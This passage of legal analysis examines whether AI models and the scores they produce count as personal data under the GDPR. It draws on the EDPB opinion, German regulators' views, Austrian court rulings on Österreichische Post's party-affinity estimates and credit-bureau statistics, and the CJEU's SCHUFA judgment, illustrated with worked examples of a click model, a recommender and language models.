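Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported that the paper had prompted fears of a split between the US and the EU. California took the opposite position to Hamburg that year in AB 1008, a law under which personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The EDPB's test depends on how likely someone is to obtain information about a person in the training data, rather than on what the system can output.

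### What German authorities and courts did next

Hamburg's authority has since moved away from the view in its paper. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), HmbBfDI warned Facebook and Instagram users that training data become "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models. Pesch (2025) writes in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* that two independent sources reported that the authority had expressly abandoned its earlier view at a court hearing in Cologne. HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, states that the EDPB's opinion replaces the Hamburg theses.

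The authority used the opinion that year to audit LLMoin, a language tool for the city's administration. It examined whether filters and the tool's standing instructions adequately limited the risk of someone extracting personal data from the language model, and found them sufficient given that only a limited group of officials could use the tool. The authority assessed the whole system and its safeguards, and the annual report does not classify the underlying model as either anonymous or personal data.

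HmbBfDI also reviewed a police project to train video-monitoring software on footage from two Hamburg squares. The software alerts officers to movements associated with danger. Its developer, a Fraunhofer research institute, said the models store only abstract parameters and reconstructing specific footage is practically impossible, because Hamburg's recordings make up a tiny share of the training data. The authority raised no fundamental objection to the training. The small share is not a strong argument on its own, since GPT-2 memorised some passages that appeared in only one document. It matters more that the software outputs alerts instead of pictures.

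The Cologne hearing concerned Meta's plan to train AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts and on their conversations with its AI. The judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, lists profile pictures, comments and reviews among the material. In May 2025 the Cologne Higher Regional Court found no breach of the GDPR after a preliminary examination, as heise's *Urgent decision* reports. Permission to use personal data for training does not settle whether the finished model contains any. Pesch criticises the judgment's lack of discussion of the model and its uses, and suspects that the judges did not realise Meta was training a general-purpose model.

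A German copyright ruling (Gesetze Bayern, 2025) dealt more directly with the technical question of whether a model can contain a text. The court held that an exception for text and data mining covers copies made while preparing training material, but not copying in the training of the model itself. It also held the operators liable when simple prompts produced protected texts. The case has gone to appeal, and copyright does not depend on whether information relates to a person. Even so, the ruling weakens the argument that a model cannot contain a text because its parameters are only numbers.

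Opinion in Germany remains divided. In July 2025 the federal data protection authority (BfDI, 2025) opened a consultation on personal data in AI models. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) presents the authority's analysis of 30 responses, more than half of them from business. One sixth of respondents thought that language models are always anonymous, one sixth thought that they never are, and two thirds wanted to assess the risk case by case. One public body considered a language model always anonymous because it is an abstract mathematical object, while another treated all language models as personal data because it thought the conditions for anonymity were unrealistic.

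In one of the responses, *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), the German digital industry association Bitkom argues that models are not databases. It says that storing data means keeping them so that someone can retrieve them in their original format, whereas a model learns statistical relationships. That is a fair description of training, but a passage that a user can retrieve word for word seems to meet Bitkom's definition of storage.

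### The scholarly case and its limits

Veale and colleagues argued in 2018 that some models are personal data, and the EDPB cites their article. They imagined a company that has dataset A and a model trained on a different dataset, B, where some people appear in both datasets. If the company can use A and the model to recover facts about these people that were only in B, the model resembles a pseudonymised version of B, and A serves as the key.

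A company that holds both the model and A would then hold personal data in the form of a model. If A belongs to somebody else, *Breyer* may lead to the same result, provided the model's holder can realistically obtain or use A. The analogy still holds after *EDPS v SRB*, but it does not make a model personal data for everyone who downloads it.

A key restores pseudonymised records exactly, while an attack on a model usually produces estimates, some of which would be equally accurate for people outside the training data. Veale and colleagues account for this by requiring the recovered facts to be more accurate for training subjects than for others. They also argue that the fact that someone was in the training data is personal data, however trivial, because under *Nowak* information of any kind can be personal data.

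Nolte and colleagues apply the argument to language models. They reply to several critics, including the Danish authority, which in 2023 compared a model to a statistical report that contains only totals and conclusions. Their main answer is that a user can type a person's name into a language model, but not into a statistical report, and receive information about that person. They add that inaccurate data can still be personal, and that the format is irrelevant, since an MP3 recording of someone's voice can be personal data even though it is also unreadable without software.

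The researchers also edited a model, GPT-J 6B, to try to show that models store facts about people. The model originally completed a sentence about the last name of the president of the United States with "Trump". After they altered some of its parameters, it produced "Macron", but it still produced "Trump" when they worded the question differently. The experiment shows that the parameters hold the fact in some form and that removing it is difficult. The GPT-2 extractions are better evidence about ordinary people, since the web mentions a president far more often than a private individual.

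The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the means of identification and argues that whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt depends on the application. This approach works well for a company that offers only a narrow tool, but it is less useful to a developer that publishes its model, because the developer cannot control what other people will type.

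Veale and colleagues themselves raise a deeper objection to this approach. They call it "disconnected and arbitrary" that people should gain rights over a model only because it has what amounts to a security flaw. A bank could fix the flaw and keep using the model to refuse loans.

### Three models under the test

The CNIL's warning signs give very different results for the click model, for a recommender with one vector per user, and for a language model trained on web pages.

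| Warning sign | Click model | Recommender | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying details in the training data | Cookie labels, not used as inputs | User IDs and purchases | Names, addresses, telephone numbers |
| Rare records | Unlikely, as only eight different lines are possible without labels | Likely, as few people buy exactly the same products | Many |
| Parameters relative to data | Three for ten million lines | A vector for every user | Often billions |
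| Output similar to the training data | No, only four probabilities | Predicted interests of the same users | Yes |

The click model should pass the EDPB's test. Querying it produces one of four probabilities, which are the same for people in the training data as for everyone else. Extracting personal data directly from the parameters is also unlikely to work. If a million lines of the log concern sports readers, half of them in the evening, removing 20 clicks by a91 would change the sports parameter by only about 0.0002. The firm rounds its parameters to one decimal place, so the change would almost certainly disappear. Even with the unrounded numbers, an attacker would need nearly all the other lines in the log to work out what a91 had done.

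Whether a model is anonymous depends on its design. A model with a parameter for each town would not be anonymous if someone could realistically identify a town's only visitor, however well it protected everyone else.

The recommender fails the test for anonymity while it contains its users' vectors, because the company can look up user 4417 and read the numbers that summarise this customer's tastes without attacking the model. The company keeps the vector to predict what the same customer will want, so the model is arguably one of those that the EDPB considers incapable of being anonymous. Replacing the ID with a random code would not make the model anonymous as long as the company used the code to choose recommendations for that customer.

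The company could sell the product vectors without the user vectors. The buyer would learn that a pair of running shoes has the vector (2, 1), which thousands of customers may have helped to determine. The product vectors could be anonymous, although the vector for a product that only one person had bought might still reveal something about that person.

A public, general-purpose language model will probably not count as anonymous. GPT-2 would not, because researchers extracted a private individual's contact details from it. Pesch considers it very likely or even certain that at least some people in the training data can be identified from such models, because researchers repeatedly succeed in extracting personal data and users can do so with prompts as simple as "Who is …". Some respondents to the German consultation objected that these prompts recover information only about public figures.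 That may reduce the harm, but information about public figures is also personal data under Article 4(1).

A model can still be personal data even if it was trained on far more data than it can store. According to Bortnikov and Gosten, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 tokens per parameter. The model therefore cannot retain everything, but it needs only a few parameters' worth of memory to retain a telephone number, and the EDPB's test requires protection for every person whose data was used to train the model.

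A narrower language model might pass, such as one used to transcribe voice messages, which Pesch considers much less likely to output personal training data than a public chatbot. If a company has fine-tuned a model on its own files, Pesch would focus on whether anyone can extract those files. The company would have to support its answer with evidence about that model and how it is used.

### People outside the training data

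Both parts of the EDPB's test concern data about the people whose data trained the model, so a credit model can pass the test regardless of how many new applicants the bank uses it to assess. The EDPB explicitly left automated decision-making, including profiling, out of its analysis and referred readers to the Working Party's 2017 guidelines.

The opinion tells authorities to check that "any output produced when querying the model does not relate to" the training subjects, which could have a wider effect. Suppose a91's ad views are in the training log and the firm later uses the click model to decide how much to bid for a91's attention. The model's output of 11.9% may relate to a91 because of that purpose. On a literal reading, the model would then fail the check, even though the same output about a newcomer with the same habits would not make it fail.

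The EDPB probably did not intend this. Elsewhere in the opinion it describes the risk as obtaining personal data related to the training data, but a91 would get 11.9% even if the firm had trained the model without a91's records. The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines also support the narrower reading, because they compare results with and without one person's data.

The EDPB states that the GDPR still applies to personal data that a controller collects and processes when it uses an anonymous model. The advertising firm must therefore still comply when it looks up what a91 has been reading.

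## When does applying a model to one person make the output personal data?

When a91's browser loads a news page, the advertising firm looks up whether a91 has viewed sports pages that week, runs the click model, links the resulting 11.9% to a91's cookie, and decides how much to bid. The reading history was already a91's personal data, provided the cookie makes a91 identifiable. The 11.9% is harder to classify because most of the evidence for it came from other people.

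### From the look-up to the bid

The click model can give only four answers, so the firm could calculate them all before anyone visits and keep them in a table. The 11.9% in that table concerns a type of visit, and nobody could identify a91 from it. Calculating the number does not by itself produce personal data about a91.

That changes when a91's browser requests a page and the firm's software selects 11.9% for this visitor. The number now describes one person's likely behaviour, so the content element is present. The firm uses the number to decide how to treat a91, and the number may affect which advert a91 gets, so the purpose and result elements are present too. If the software runs the formula afresh for each visit, it calculates the number and links it to a91 in one operation, so the output is a91's personal data from the start.

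| Step | Content | Purpose | Result | Status of the 11.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a91's reading | What a91 has read | To predict a91's interest | Likely, once the model runs | Does not exist yet |
| Calculate all four answers in advance | Types of visit | To treat future visitors | None for a91 yet | Not a91's personal data |
| Connect 11.9% to a91 | a91's likely behaviour | To value an advert for a91 | Likely | a91's personal data |
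| Bid | a91's likely behaviour | To value an advert for a91 | a91 may get a different advert | Still a91's personal data |

A prediction can be about someone even if the predicted event has not happened. The Article 29 Working Party gave the example of an insurer's assessment that "Titius is not expected to die soon". The 11.9% would still be a91's personal data even if the firm never placed the bid, because the purpose element covers information that somebody is likely to use.

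### The party affinities

Austrian courts examined the third step in a series of cases about Österreichische Post, the national postal company, which also sells addresses for marketing. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) sets out the facts in its judgment *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021).

From 2017, the company paid polling institutes to run anonymous surveys. The pollsters asked people about their interest in election advertising and recorded their age, education, income and place of residence. The company used these characteristics to define marketing groups. For each group, it combined the survey answers with regional election results to calculate how likely members were to want advertising from each of five parties. It then placed named people from its address database in these groups and gave each person the group's values, on a scale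 from "very low" to "very high".

A person's record could therefore contain a name, an address, a date of birth and a "high" affinity for a party, although the company had never asked that person about politics or asked for consent.

After press reports about the trade, the Austrian data protection authority opened an investigation in January 2019. A month later it ordered the company to stop processing the affinities and delete them. The company appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, which ruled in November 2020 that the affinities were personal data. BDK Advokati's *Austria* summarises how the court applied the three elements. Each value was information about a particular person, even if it did not reveal that person's actual opinion. The purpose of the values was to save parties the cost of advertising to people who were not interested. As a result, some people received the advertising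 and others did not.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof upheld the ban on processing in December 2021. The company had attached the values to people it knew by name, so nobody disputed that the people were identified. The judges thought there could be no serious doubt that the values were information about those people, so they saw no need to refer the question to the CJEU.

A man whom the company had linked to the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ) brought a separate civil case. On 15 April 2021, in case 6 Ob 35/21x, Austria's Supreme Court also held that the estimate was personal data. The man's claim for €1,000 in damages went on to the CJEU, which ruled only on compensation. According to the CJEU's press release on the claim, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), the company had not passed his estimated affinity on to anyone, so the Austrian judges evidently did not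 require anyone to act on the estimate before it could count as his personal data.

2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court upheld a heavy fine against the company for processing the affinities without a legal basis.

### Does a probability describe only the group?

Österreichische Post mainly argued that each value described an anonymous marketing group, and that assigning someone to the group produced at most a guess about that person. It made this argument before Austria's Federal Administrative Court in *TE Bvwg Erkenntnis 2021/5/20 W214 2226350-1* (2021). The company had rated the woman who brought the case as having a "very high" affinity for one political party. She had also complained about labels such as "night owl" and "keen on sport".

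The company pointed out that everyone with the same characteristics got the same values and that the woman's own opinions were not used in the calculation. It could also generate different affinities for different addresses. It compared its method to the averages that Austria's statistics office calculates for small map squares, and said the industry had worked this way for 40 years without anyone treating it as a data protection matter.

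The company was right that the probability came from other people and could not show what the woman wanted. But a party buys her label to decide whether to send her a leaflet, and it can use the group's average for that decision only once somebody connects the average to her. The data protection authority similarly said that the company could not personalise advertising without a clear link to a person.

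The authority also argued, less convincingly, that the company must have considered the affinities personal data because it had disclosed them when the woman asked for her data. The company replied that it was free to disclose more than the law required, which seems fair.

The Supreme Court answered the group objection by distinguishing a collective statement about a group from a statement that marks an individual as a member of it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof quoted this passage and applied the same distinction. The company had assigned the probabilities to particular people and processed them in that form, so it no longer mattered that they began as statistics.

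Österreichische Post also relied on *YS*, in which the CJEU held that a legal analysis was not the applicant's personal data. The Austrian judges found a legal analysis "not comparable" to a result stating a particular person's political leaning. Their finding fits the distinction between a general rule and a conclusion about somebody.

The company also argued that people could not correct an affinity, because it did not depend on anything they had done. It reasoned that, since the GDPR gives people a right to correct their personal data, information that nobody can correct cannot be personal data. However, the woman could have shown that the company had put her in the wrong group by using an old address or the wrong date of birth. Under *Nowak*, a candidate can seek a similar correction when an institute mixes up two candidates' scripts.

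### The contrast with election analysis

The company argued that if affinities were personal data, publishing election results would be unlawful, because they also let readers assign people to groups of voters. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected the comparison. An election analysis might report that 40% of men under 44 in a district voted for a certain party, but it does not apply that figure to any particular man to estimate how he probably voted.

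The company replied that anyone who knew a man's age and address could make the connection. The judges answered that this confused two parts of the definition. A third party's ability to identify someone matters only if the information relates to an individual, and an anonymous election analysis normally does not. If a campaign worker reads the analysis and writes "probably one of ours" beside a voter's name, the note is that voter's personal data, but the published analysis still isn't.

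According to PPC Land, the same court repeated in June 2026 that individual scores are personal data, in a case about the general statistics used to calculate them.

Austria's Supreme Court (OGH, 2019) distinguishes probabilities that assess an identifiable person from mere forecasts or planning figures. An estimate that a party will need 4,000 leaflets for a district is presumably a planning figure, since it is not about any particular person.

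### Wrong guesses

An estimate can be personal data even if it is wrong. Both Austrian supreme courts held that the truth of the information is irrelevant. A committed Green voter labelled as having a "high" affinity for the FPÖ therefore has the same protection as an FPÖ member with the same label.

A rule that covered only correct guesses would exclude people about whom the guess was wrong, who have the most reason to complain. They would have to reveal their real political opinions to find out whether the law protected them. The rule would also be hard to apply to probabilities, since the 11.9% estimate would not be wrong merely because a91 did not click.

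### Sensitive guesses

A guess about a person can fall under stricter rules if it concerns a sensitive subject. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data "revealing" certain sensitive facts, including political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Österreichische Post argued that statistics about other people could not reveal a person's political opinions.

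The Supreme Court disagreed because Article 9 is meant to prevent discrimination, and an employer or official can discriminate against someone for a suspected opinion as easily as for a real one. It accepted that data are not sensitive merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from them, but the company had stated its conclusion outright. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof added that indirect indications are enough if an average, objective observer could recognise the opinion, and that a low affinity for every party also conveys a political attitude.

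The Federal Administrative Court also rejected the company's fallback argument that Austrian trade law allowed it to use marketing classifications. BDK Advokati explain that the exception in Article 9 requires a substantial public interest, and the court did not think a marketing company's economic interests qualified.

The CJEU considered sensitive inferences in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), also known as *OT*. OT was the director of a publicly funded environmental organisation in Lithuania. The country's ethics commission found that he had broken the law by not filing a declaration of private interests. The declaration had to name his spouse or partner, and the commission would have published most of it online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers might deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

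The CJEU held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly" someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. It reasoned that Article 9 would lose much of its effect if it did not cover facts that people can work out by comparison or deduction.

*OT* supports the Austrian rulings but does not settle how reliable a guess must be. A partner's name is usually good evidence of someone's sexual orientation, whereas a person's age, education and address are weak evidence of how they vote. The judgment also concerned publication on the internet, where anyone could make the deduction. It is unlikely to affect an advertising firm that privately predicts an interest in running shoes, but much more likely to affect one that predicts an interest in insulin pumps, because that could indicate that the visitor has diabetes.

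### When producing a score is itself a decision

The advertising firm calculates its own score and acts on it, but in consumer credit different companies often do these two things. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights, claiming trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

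Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU first interpreted this article in a case about credit scoring, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the applicant's score is too low.

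The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies, such as the applicant's explicit consent.

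The CJEU did not need to decide whether a score is personal data, because everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which by definition evaluates a person. But it described scoring in terms that Österreichische Post might have used. It said that the agency assigns someone to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group did. The court readily treated the result as a probability "concerning" the applicant.

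A score can be personal data without being a decision under Article 22. The 11.9% score concerns a91, but using it to choose a shoe advert will rarely affect anyone as seriously as refusing them a loan.

### Scores that nobody stores

The advertising firm might keep the 11.9% in its server's working memory for a few milliseconds and delete it when the auction ends. None of these rulings concerned a score that a company had never stored. But the definition in Article 4(1) doesn't require information to exist for a minimum time, and under the GDPR, using personal data counts as processing even if the data isn't stored. The Article 29 Working Party also took the view that personal data can take any form, including binary code in a computer's memory.

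Courts have ruled on scores even after companies deleted them. SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had erased OQ's score, but the Court still answered the German judges' question because they needed to know which rules had applied. Because Österreichische Post had deleted the affinities of the woman who complained, the Federal Administrative Court lifted the order to erase them, but it confirmed that the company had violated her rights. The company failed to overturn that finding in the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *TE Vwgh Beschluss 2022/10/19 Ro 2021/04/0023* (2022).

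A score that exists for only a moment should be treated the same way. If the law required storage, a lender could refuse thousands of applicants based on automated scores, delete each score immediately and claim that it had never processed any personal data in producing them. In SCHUFA, the CJEU rejected a narrow reading of "decision" partly because that reading would have made Article 22 easy to circumvent.

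Keeping the score only briefly could still affect whether a91 is identifiable. The Working Party thought that controllers should consider whether identification is likely while they keep the data. Nobody is likely to discover a91's name within a few milliseconds, so if identification requires a name, the firm has a better argument that the momentary score is anonymous. That argument fails if distinguishing a91 from other visitors is enough, because the firm does that during those milliseconds.

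Deleting the score may not remove the information. The firm values a click at €1, so anyone with a log showing that it bid 11.9 cents for a91's attention can work out the exact score. The firm can also recalculate the score if it still has the model, a91's reading history and the time of the visit.

### A score for a street

A mail-order company might find that customers on a street of 200 households failed to pay for 9% of their orders, compared with 3% across the city. In a table of streets, the 9% figure does not relate to any particular resident. But if someone who moved there last week orders a washing machine and the company demands payment in advance because of that figure, the company is using it to evaluate one identified customer and decide how to treat them. In that use, the figure is the customer's personal data, even though it is a poor estimate for someone who has never missed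 a payment and whose orders did not contribute to it.

The Austrian Supreme Court gave a similar example, in which someone assigns a street's residents to a purchasing-power class based on the local population and so marks each of them as a member of a group. German law also treats such scores as being about people. It defines scoring as using a probability of "specific future behaviour of a natural person" to decide on a contract, and forbids companies to base the probability on address data alone. These rules show how German legislators thought about the problem, but they cannot determine what the GDPR means.

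Occasionally the figure for the street is personal data even before anyone applies it to a person. The OGH held that statistics are not personal data if they no longer allow conclusions about an individual, which depends on the size of the group, the level of aggregation and the characteristics listed. If the street has only one house, the figure may reveal one family's debts. A figure for a larger group can also reveal something about each member if they are all alike, as in "All 12 households failed to pay."

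### A score on a shared device

Suppose a father reads sports pages on the family tablet and his daughter picks it up in the evening. The firm recognises the browser, calculates 11.9% from the father's reading history, and shows the advert to the daughter.

In a comparable example from the Article 29 Working Party, an office telephone's call log might relate to the employee who normally uses the phone, or to cleaners who ring in to confirm when they leave, depending on why someone consults the log. By the same reasoning, the 11.9% could relate to the father because it reflects his reading, and to the daughter because the firm uses it to decide what to show her.

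It is harder to decide who is identifiable, because the cookie distinguishes the tablet from other devices but not the daughter from her father. There is a good argument that the father, as the regular reader, is identifiable through it. The OGH similarly treated the electricity consumption recorded by smart meters as the customer's personal data, although a meter normally doesn't show who in a household used the power. The daughter's case is less certain, but she is probably identifiable too if the firm can recognise her by her browsing habits or the times she uses the tablet. Someone who borrows the tablet once is probably not identifiable unless the firm has other information about them.

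### A label shared by thousands

The advertising firm might put a91 in a segment called "evening sports readers" with 40,000 other visitors. In a91's record, that label is personal data because the cookie identifies the person and the label gives information about them, even though the label by itself could not identify anyone. Similarly, "female" is personal data in a named patient's file although it applies to half the population.

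The party affinities were not unique either. With five parties and four levels of affinity, there were only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations. If the company had labelled all of Austria's about nine million inhabitants, each combination would have applied to almost 9,000 people on average. Neither supreme court thought that a value had to be unique to relate to the person it was assigned to.

In a list of 40,000 cookies marked "evening sports reader", each line relates to a different person. The number of people who share the label matters once the firm removes the cookies, because a total for the whole segment is no more personal than the shoe company's monthly figures.

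## Does using a model on someone make the model itself their personal data?

A credit score is the personal data of the person it rates, but much of what goes into it is the same for everyone. On 11 June 2026, in case Ra 2026/04/0001, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) held that general statistics did not become a man's personal data just because a credit bureau had used them to calculate his score.

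### The statistics behind a credit score

According to PPC Land, the man asked the bureau in April 2021 for the data it held on him, and in September he complained that its answer was incomplete. The Austrian data protection authority partly agreed. It found that the bureau had not given him the information about automated decisions that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires, but it saw no evidence that the bureau was processing further personal data about him.

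The man challenged that last finding before the Federal Administrative Court. He argued that the statistical values were tied to him because they depended on his age and place of residence. The court agreed on 14 November 2025 and gave the bureau four weeks to disclose the values. The court relied on the party-affinity cases, in which Austrian courts had treated statistical estimates of named people's politics as those people's personal data.

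The Verwaltungsgerichtshof thought this read the affinity cases too broadly. Those cases concerned estimates that a company had attributed to particular people, and they did not make the abstract figures behind the estimates personal data. The credit bureau's values reflected broad economic developments and might be the same for many people. In themselves, they were not attributable to any individual, and using one in a calculation about the man did not change that.

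Suppose the bureau starts with the man's payment history, adjusts for a 7% unemployment rate in his region, and arrives at a score of 412. Under the ruling, the score is his personal data but the unemployment rate is not. That seems right for a rate in a table of regions. But the bureau may also record that it applied the rate to this man because of where he lives. That record is about him, and it ought to be his personal data even if the rate alone is not. The court's reasoning, as PPC Land reports it, deals only with the rate itself.

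The distinction is also hard to draw when a formula is very simple. If the bureau passed on only the default rate for the man's district, the statistic and the score would be the same number, and he could ask for it as his score. If the bureau added a second input, he could no longer ask for the district's default rate.

Dalla Corte (2019), in *Scoping personal data*, had reached the opposite conclusion about a similar figure. On this view, a neighbourhood's average income becomes a resident's personal data only when somebody links it to that resident, who must be identifiable, and uses it as a proxy in their credit rating. By that reasoning, the man should probably have won.

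The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not decide whether the bureau had to disclose the values under Article 15(1)(h), because parallel proceedings were dealing with that part of the man's request. In another consumer's case, decided the same day, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) held that Article 15(1)(h) applies only if an automated decision has actually been made about the person asking, and that the mere possibility of one is not enough. A mail-order company had looked up that consumer's score in 2019, but the lower court had not established whether any decision followed.

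The man's case also concerned values that the bureau fed into its algorithm, not numbers that an algorithm had learned. But the reasoning would probably extend to the click model's parameters, because the 1.5 for sports pages is the same for every visitor and can't be attributed to any of them.

### Does a model relate to the people it is built to judge?

The main argument that using a model on someone makes the model their personal data rests on the purpose element of the Article 29 Working Party's test. Under that element, information can relate to a person if someone is likely to use it to evaluate that person or treat them in a certain way. A house's value has many uses, only some of which concern the owner, whereas the 1.5 is used only to help the firm estimate what a visitor's attention is worth.

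A similar argument relies on the result element. If the firm raised the 1.5 parameter to 2, the click probability for every evening sports reader would rise from 11.9% to 18.2%, and the firm's bids would rise too. Changing one parameter affects far more people than changing one score.

The argument from effects would count too much as personal data. When a central bank raises its interest rate, a commercial bank uses the new rate to recalculate the instalments of everyone with a variable-rate mortgage. A borrower may pay hundreds of euros more a month, but it would be strange to call the central bank's rate that borrower's personal data. The rate affects the borrower only in combination with the size and terms of their loan, just as the 1.5 affects a91 only in combination with what a91 has read.

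The argument from purpose is harder to dismiss. One answer is that the Working Party wrote of information relating to "a certain person". In most of its examples, that person exists before anyone uses the information, such as the owner of a house or the driver of a taxi. There is no such person when the firm finishes training the click model, because the model will apply to whoever loads the page, including people who have never been online.

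The Working Party did accept that the person may be unknown. In one of its examples, a transport company keeps a register of graffiti on its vehicles, with photographs of the sprayers' "tags". The company may never find out who the sprayers are, yet the Working Party still considered the register personal data because the company keeps it to identify them. But each tag already had an author when the company photographed it, whereas the 1.5 has no such connection to a future visitor.

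This answer is less convincing for a bank that builds a model only to rate its 40,000 existing customers. The bank knows their names before training starts, so it cannot say that the people it will rate are unidentifiable. It would have to argue that the model does not relate to them.

### Legal rules and examination questions

The bank could rely on *YS*, in which the CJEU rejected the argument that an abstract interpretation of the law relates to an asylum seeker when an official applies it to them. A model is similar because it is also a general rule that someone applies to one set of facts after another.

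However, *YS* is not a very secure basis for the argument. In *The law of everything*, Purtova (2018) reads the later *Nowak* judgment as effectively reversing the narrow view of "relating to" in *YS*. If that is correct, the bank needs another precedent.

In *Nowak*, the CJEU did not treat the examination questions as the candidate's personal data. An institute writes questions to evaluate its candidates, it may well know who has registered, and a hard question can make someone fail. If purpose or effect were always enough to make information personal data, the questions would be the personal data of everyone who sat the examination.

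The Court did not explain why the questions fall outside the definition, so this is an inference from the result. The inference fits models well, because the parameters correspond to the questions and the marking scheme, a91's reading history to the answers, and the 11.9% to the mark.

Unlike a legal rule or an examination question, a model contains a claim about the people it is applied to. The 1.5 means that people who read sports pages are more likely to click than people who don't. This claim is about no one in particular, but a critic could reasonably say that it is closer to the content element than an examination question is.

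Korff proposed adding a statement to the GDPR that profiles relate to anyone they may be applied to, which would have settled the matter. The final text does not include the statement, but this is weak evidence of what the legislators thought, since they may have considered it either wrong or unnecessary.

### What if a91 could erase a parameter?

If the 1.5 were a91's personal data, a91 might be able to have it erased. The model would then treat sports readers like everyone else. The click probability for an evening visitor who reads sports pages would fall from 11.9% to 2.9%, and the firm would cut its bids for all such visitors because one of them had requested erasure.

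If a model were the personal data of everyone it could be used on, people could make incompatible demands about it. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model adds points for applicants who own their home. The parameter that adds those points would be the personal data of every potential applicant. A tenant would want the bank to delete it, and a homeowner would want the bank to keep it.

A target person would also have much more power over the model than a training subject, whose records hardly affect the parameters. The target person could remove a parameter altogether, despite having contributed nothing to the model.

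The CJEU seldom accepts awkward consequences like these as a reason to narrow the definition. Purtova gives two examples. In *Lindqvist*, a woman who had written about other people on a web page argued that it was unreasonable to treat merely mentioning a name online as automatic processing of data. In *Google Spain*, the Advocate General urged the Court to interpret the directive's scope proportionately, because its broad definitions would cover an unprecedented range of situations. In both cases the Court kept the scope wide and left proportionality to how the rules are applied. In *Nowak* it added that whether information is classified as personal data cannot depend on the rights that would follow.

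So a court that considered the 1.5 to be a91's personal data could still refuse the erasure, for example to protect other people, without changing its definition of personal data. Personal data can already relate to more than one person, as an examiner's comments relate to both the candidate and the examiner.

The firm can delete a91's score of 11.9% without changing anyone else's, but nobody can delete the 1.5 for a91 alone, because no part of that number concerns a91 more than any other visitor.

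### From 5,000 residents to one

The case for treating a statistic as nobody's personal data weakens as the group it describes shrinks. Suppose 200 of a district's 5,000 residents have defaulted on a loan, a rate of 4%. One more default would raise the rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and someone who knows that Anna lives in the district learns almost nothing about her from the rate.

For more detail, a credit bureau might divide the residents by street, age and type of housing, until one category contains only Anna and Ben. Its default rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If it is 0% or 100%, anyone who knows who is in the category learns both their histories. If it is 50%, Anna can work out Ben's history from her own. Anyone else who knows they are the two residents learns that exactly one of them defaulted, which is still information about both.

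Statisticians often adjust figures for small groups because they are unreliable. The bureau could pull each rate towards the city's average of 3% by adding 100 imaginary residents, three of whom defaulted:

adjusted rate = (defaults + 3) / (residents + 100)

For Anna and Ben, this gives 2.9% if neither defaulted, 3.9% if one did and 4.9% if both did. All three look like ordinary district averages, but anyone who knows the formula and the size of the group can work out from the figure how many of the two defaulted, even if the bureau rounds it to 3%, 4% or 5%.

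Even a large group's default rate can reveal whether one person defaulted. Suppose the bureau publishes a rate of 4.00% for the 5,000 residents, which means 200 defaulters, and a rate of 3.98% a week later, after one resident has moved away. If nothing else has changed, there are now 199 defaulters among 4,999 people, so the person who left had defaulted. Otherwise, the new rate would still have rounded to 4.00%.

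The Working Party gave the example of a town of 6,000 with only one doctor. Most residents can't be identified in a group that large, but the doctor can be if a table lists residents by profession. The Working Party advised statisticians to drop such a criterion or add others that "dilute" the result, and to decide in each situation how small a group may be.

At the far end, a model can contain a number that applies to only one person. Suppose the firm notices that a91 rarely clicks on anything and adds an adjustment of −1.2 for a91 to the model. For an evening visit after a91 has read sports pages, the sum falls from −2 to −3.2, and the probability from 11.9% to 3.9%. The Working Party considered patterns found in a doctor's prescriptions to be the doctor's personal data, even if the patients are anonymous. The −1.2 describes the same kind of pattern in a91's clicks.

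| Number in the model | People behind it | Is it personal data before anyone applies it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4% default rate | 5,000 residents | Normally not |
| 50% default rate | Anna and Ben | Yes, for a holder who can tell who they are |
| −1.2 adjustment | a91 | Yes, if the cookie makes a91 identifiable |

The 50% relates to Anna and Ben because it reveals something about their own loans. If Carla moves into the same category and a lender rates her at 50%, the rating is her personal data, but the figure in the bureau's table still concerns only Anna and Ben. Part of a model derived from a small group can therefore be the personal data of the people in that group without being the personal data of everyone the model is used on. The −1.2 is both derived from a91's data and used on a91. It also passes the erasure test, since the firm could delete it without affecting anyone else.

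The Austrian ruling is consistent with this. It held only that general macroeconomic statistics are not personal data "in principle", and a default rate for two people is not that kind of statistic.

### "The law of everything"

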